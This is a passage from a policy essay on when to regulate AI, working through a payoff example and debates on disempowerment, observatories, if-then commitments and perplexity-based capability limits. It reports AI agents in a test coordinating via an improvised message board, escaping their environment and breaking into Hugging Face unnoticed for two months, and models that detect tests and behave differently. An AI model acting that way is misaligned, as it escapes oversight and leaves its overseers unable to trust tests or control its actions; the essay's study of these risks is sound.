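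If the society begins with full use, it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 in the first period. It then learns whether the system is safe. If it is, the society gains another 10. Otherwise, it withdraws the system and loses R, which measures entrenchment. R is at most 30, because above that the society would lose less by keeping the system and accepting the harm. The expected total is 2 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2R, or 10 − 0.2R.

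If the society begins with limited use, its expected payoff in the first period is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 12 = 0.8. If the system is harmful, the harm appears with probability q, and the society then withdraws the system without further loss. If no harm appears, the society moves to full use, which is a mistake if the system is harmful. The expected payoff in the second period is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − q) × 30, so the expected total is 2.8 + 6q.

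| Cost of withdrawal (R) | Full use first | Limited use first, q = 1 | Limited use first, q = 0.5 | Limited use first, q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| 15 | 7 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 4 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 2.8 |

If a limited trial always reveals harm, starting small is better when withdrawal costs more than 6. If it reveals harm half the time, starting small is better only when withdrawal costs more than 21. If it reveals nothing, starting small is never better, however entrenched the system would become, because society gives up benefits in the first period and then makes the same mistake in the second.

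If, in the same example, nobody uses the system in the first period and research finds the harm with probability q, the total is 2 + 6q, which is 0.8 less than for a limited trial with the same q. A complete pause is therefore better than a limited trial only if research is more likely than the trial to find the harm by more than about 13 percentage points.

People who disagree about when to act on AI often assume different values of R and q. Someone should want to start small if they think AI will soon be very hard to remove and that careful trials would expose its dangers, but not if they think companies can easily withdraw it or that trials reveal little. The example leaves out competition, which may turn limited use into full use before anyone has decided that full use is safe.

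### Acting before people lose the means to act

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) expects R to become enormous. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Firms need workers, whose wages give them money to spend, and states need tax revenue, which gives them a reason to listen to taxpayers. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour. If AI did most of the work, a state could live on taxes from AI companies and would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

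Reliance on AI would not have to be planned to grow. A firm that insisted on human decisions would lose business to firms that did not. People would stop training for work they expected AI to take over, leaving employers with fewer skilled people and more reason to use AI. This "anticipatory disinvestment" resembles Collingridge's hedging circle, since expecting AI to take over the work helps bring that about. The companies that gained would also have more money to influence the rules.

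The best argument for early action is that people may lose the power to act later. In most of Collingridge's examples, change becomes difficult, but the people who want it keep their votes, incomes and ability to strike. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken those as well, so a society that waited for clear evidence might be unable to act on it. They admit that nobody has a plausible plan for preventing this.

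Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences replies in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that people would resist such a future. He objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out protest, political conflict and the ways people reinterpret a technology and turn against it. He thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden break in politics before the technology arrives.

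History supports Jedlička's general point, and the campaigns against leaded gasoline and for GPT-4o show that small groups can change what companies do. But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues claim that this need will shrink. If that is right, resistance has the best chance of working early, so Jedlička's objection makes the outcome they describe less likely but doesn't weaken the case for acting early. The evidence so far on dependence in the workplace is too thin to show how fast the need for people is shrinking, if it is.

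Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026), in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*, make a more practical case for restraint. They write that nineteenth-century steam engine manufacturers argued that innovation was too fast for rules, and that boilers kept exploding into the early 1900s. Their main recent example is an accident at OpenAI in 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents in a security test coordinated through an improvised message board, got out of their test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The agents had first opened unauthorised channels in May, but OpenAI did not detect the activity until mid-July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

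The accident is strong evidence that even a leading developer can take two months to notice that it has lost control of a system. It supports controls on developers more directly than it supports slowing adoption, because it happened in a developer's internal test. The agents would still have got out if schools and offices had adopted AI at half the speed.

### Watching closely and responding fast

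Others fear that early rules will do lasting damage. A chartered engineer who writes as prof serious (2026) argues in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* that when officials restrict a technology because they do not understand its risks, they can prolong the uncertainty by preventing the experiments that would have helped them understand. Engineers also design their systems around the rule, and those designs remain even if officials later repeal it. Berg and Singer described a similar case when they complained that American agencies still judged genetically modified crops by criteria from the 1970s debate.

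The engineer instead proposes an observatory with access to data on how people use AI and to reports of accidents and near misses, and with enough technical staff to interpret them. It would pass its findings directly to authorities that could quickly order changes or restrict a particular use. Evidence from testing and near misses would be enough to justify action, so authorities would not have to wait until people were harmed.

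In the worked example, this plan tries to raise q and lower R at the same time. It would suit harms that people can see and reverse, but no response is fast enough to recall a model once its weights are public. An observatory also needs a law that makes companies hand over data, and an authority needs the power to intervene before an emergency begins. The American surgeon general had neither in 1925. Watching and responding therefore also requires early legislation, though of a kind less likely to distort the technology.

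It is still uncertain how often early restrictions prove mistaken, because the best count of false alarms started from complaints rather than a fair sample. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) raises a milder version of the engineer's worry, that detailed requirements may freeze early assumptions into law. This is an objection to a style of regulation more than to its timing.

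The European Union has tried to act early and stay flexible. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) presents the EU's AI Act as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma. The act places stricter duties on riskier uses and requires each member state to provide a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which developers can test a system before selling it. Officials can suspend the test if serious problems appear.

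Sandboxes do make mistakes easier to correct. Eguiluz and colleagues' historical evidence is less convincing as a case for acting early, because both of their examples, drug laws and air travel, show late regulation working. The United States tightened its drug law after thalidomide had injured more than 10,000 babies. An air passenger's risk of a fatal crash fell from 1 in 25,000 departures in 1959 to 1 in 29 million in recent years, but commercial aviation was already decades old by 1959.

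### Preparing while adoption is slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think there is more time to act than most of the other participants do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and adopting those products. Each step can only happen so fast, so they expect large economic effects to take decades, as they did with electricity, even if methods improve quickly.

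Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of controlling the materials needed for a biological attack, a defence that does not depend on the AI model. Such measures are useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly, but drastic restrictions designed for a superintelligence could do a lot of damage if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. Gans's model supports part of this argument, because in it a society that is better able to limit the damage from AI needs to know less about the danger in advance.

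Many organisations still use AI only lightly, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. But individual use has grown very fast. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that at least 700 million people used AI each week and noted that it had spread faster than the personal computer. The more important objection is that some harms do not require wide adoption. One criminal group with a capable model can attack a hospital that has never bought AI. Slow adoption gives a society time to deal with dependence on AI, but not necessarily with its misuse. Resilience is a sensible answer to misuse, but governments would have to build it as fast as the models improve.

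### Agreeing on the response in advance

Another way to handle the dilemma is to decide now what to do if particular evidence appears later. Researchers call this an if-then commitment. A company might promise, for example, not to release a model without certain safeguards if tests show that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks in 2025. Most of these frameworks are voluntary.

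A promise to act if certain evidence appears is attractive because people can agree on the response before anyone knows who will lose by it. If the evidence never appears, they give up little by having promised. If it does appear, they can respond sooner because they do not have to spend years negotiating.

Conditional commitments can go wrong when the company making them also judges the evidence, as when Ethyl promised to withdraw leaded gasoline and DuPont promised to withdraw CFCs if evidence showed them to be harmful. Such a commitment is worth much more if someone independent decides whether the condition has been met and can enforce the response.

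AI companies' commitments also depend on unreliable tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently. A dangerous model could therefore pass a test that should have triggered the safeguards.

### How much time there is

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its tasks, mostly in software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

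If that rate continued for two years, about as long as a law might take to pass, time horizons would grow a hundredfold. Models would then do tasks that take a person 2,700 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. If time horizons doubled only once a year, they would reach 108 hours after two years. A rule written to fit today's models would probably be obsolete in the first case and still usable in the second.

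Forecasters disagree about how quickly AI will advance. The AI Futures Project said in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He still saw about a 20 percent chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. Even on his forecast, basing policy on the assumption that there are decades to spare is a considerable risk.

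AI may become entrenched in organisations much more slowly than its capabilities improve. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, output took about nine months to double after programmers began using AI.

Rapid progress leaves less time to observe each model before a more capable one replaces it, which makes trials less informative. In the worked example, if q falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the value of starting small drops from 5.8 to 4, and starting small is no longer better at any cost of withdrawal up to 30. Slower progress would give observers more time and raise q again.

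Rapid progress also raises the stakes later on. Suppose every amount in the second period of the example triples, so that withdrawal can cost up to 90. With q at 0.5, starting small is now better if withdrawal costs more than 51, or 57 percent of the maximum, compared with 70 percent before. This share falls because the benefits given up in the first period are now smaller relative to the second-period amounts. Acemoglu and Lensman reached their surprising result partly for this reason.

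### Limits on capability

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the leading AI companies wanted a way to slow down and had asked the American government to help build the tools to do so (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). After the break-in at Hugging Face, Sam Altman said that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to "harden" around its new abilities (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

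On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability (OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*). Before crossing each limit, a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future.

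This is an if-then commitment that several rivals would make together, so they need a measure that works for all of them. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the three words that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal of that, 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss.

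Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of a shared measure and published his company's own figures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he raises three objections to basing a limit on loss. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it reflects only the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for doing tasks well, and it learns to write programs and solve scientific problems. Laboratories could also game the measure easily. And a limit on loss would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit does not cover.

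In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among open-weight models with the same perplexity, scores on general tests rose over time about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (52 percent, with a range of 35 to 75). If the most advanced models behave the same way, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. By a very rough calculation from METR's figures, time horizons would then double every seven months and grow elevenfold in two years instead of a hundredfold.

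Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, or whether it would hold if a limit pushed every laboratory into other kinds of training. Progress might then slow by less. A delay of this size could still help regulators if somebody used it to study the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. Laboratories would find it harder to get around a limit that combined perplexity with tests of finished models, although those tests have the weaknesses that Bengio and colleagues describe.

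Whether the proposal works also depends on which developers accept it. A company that stops at a limit loses customers to competitors that continue, much as a platform with a less absorbing feed would. Raschka estimated that in early December the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models. If American companies waited at a limit for a year and Chinese developers did not, an open-weight model might pass the limit well before the year ended.
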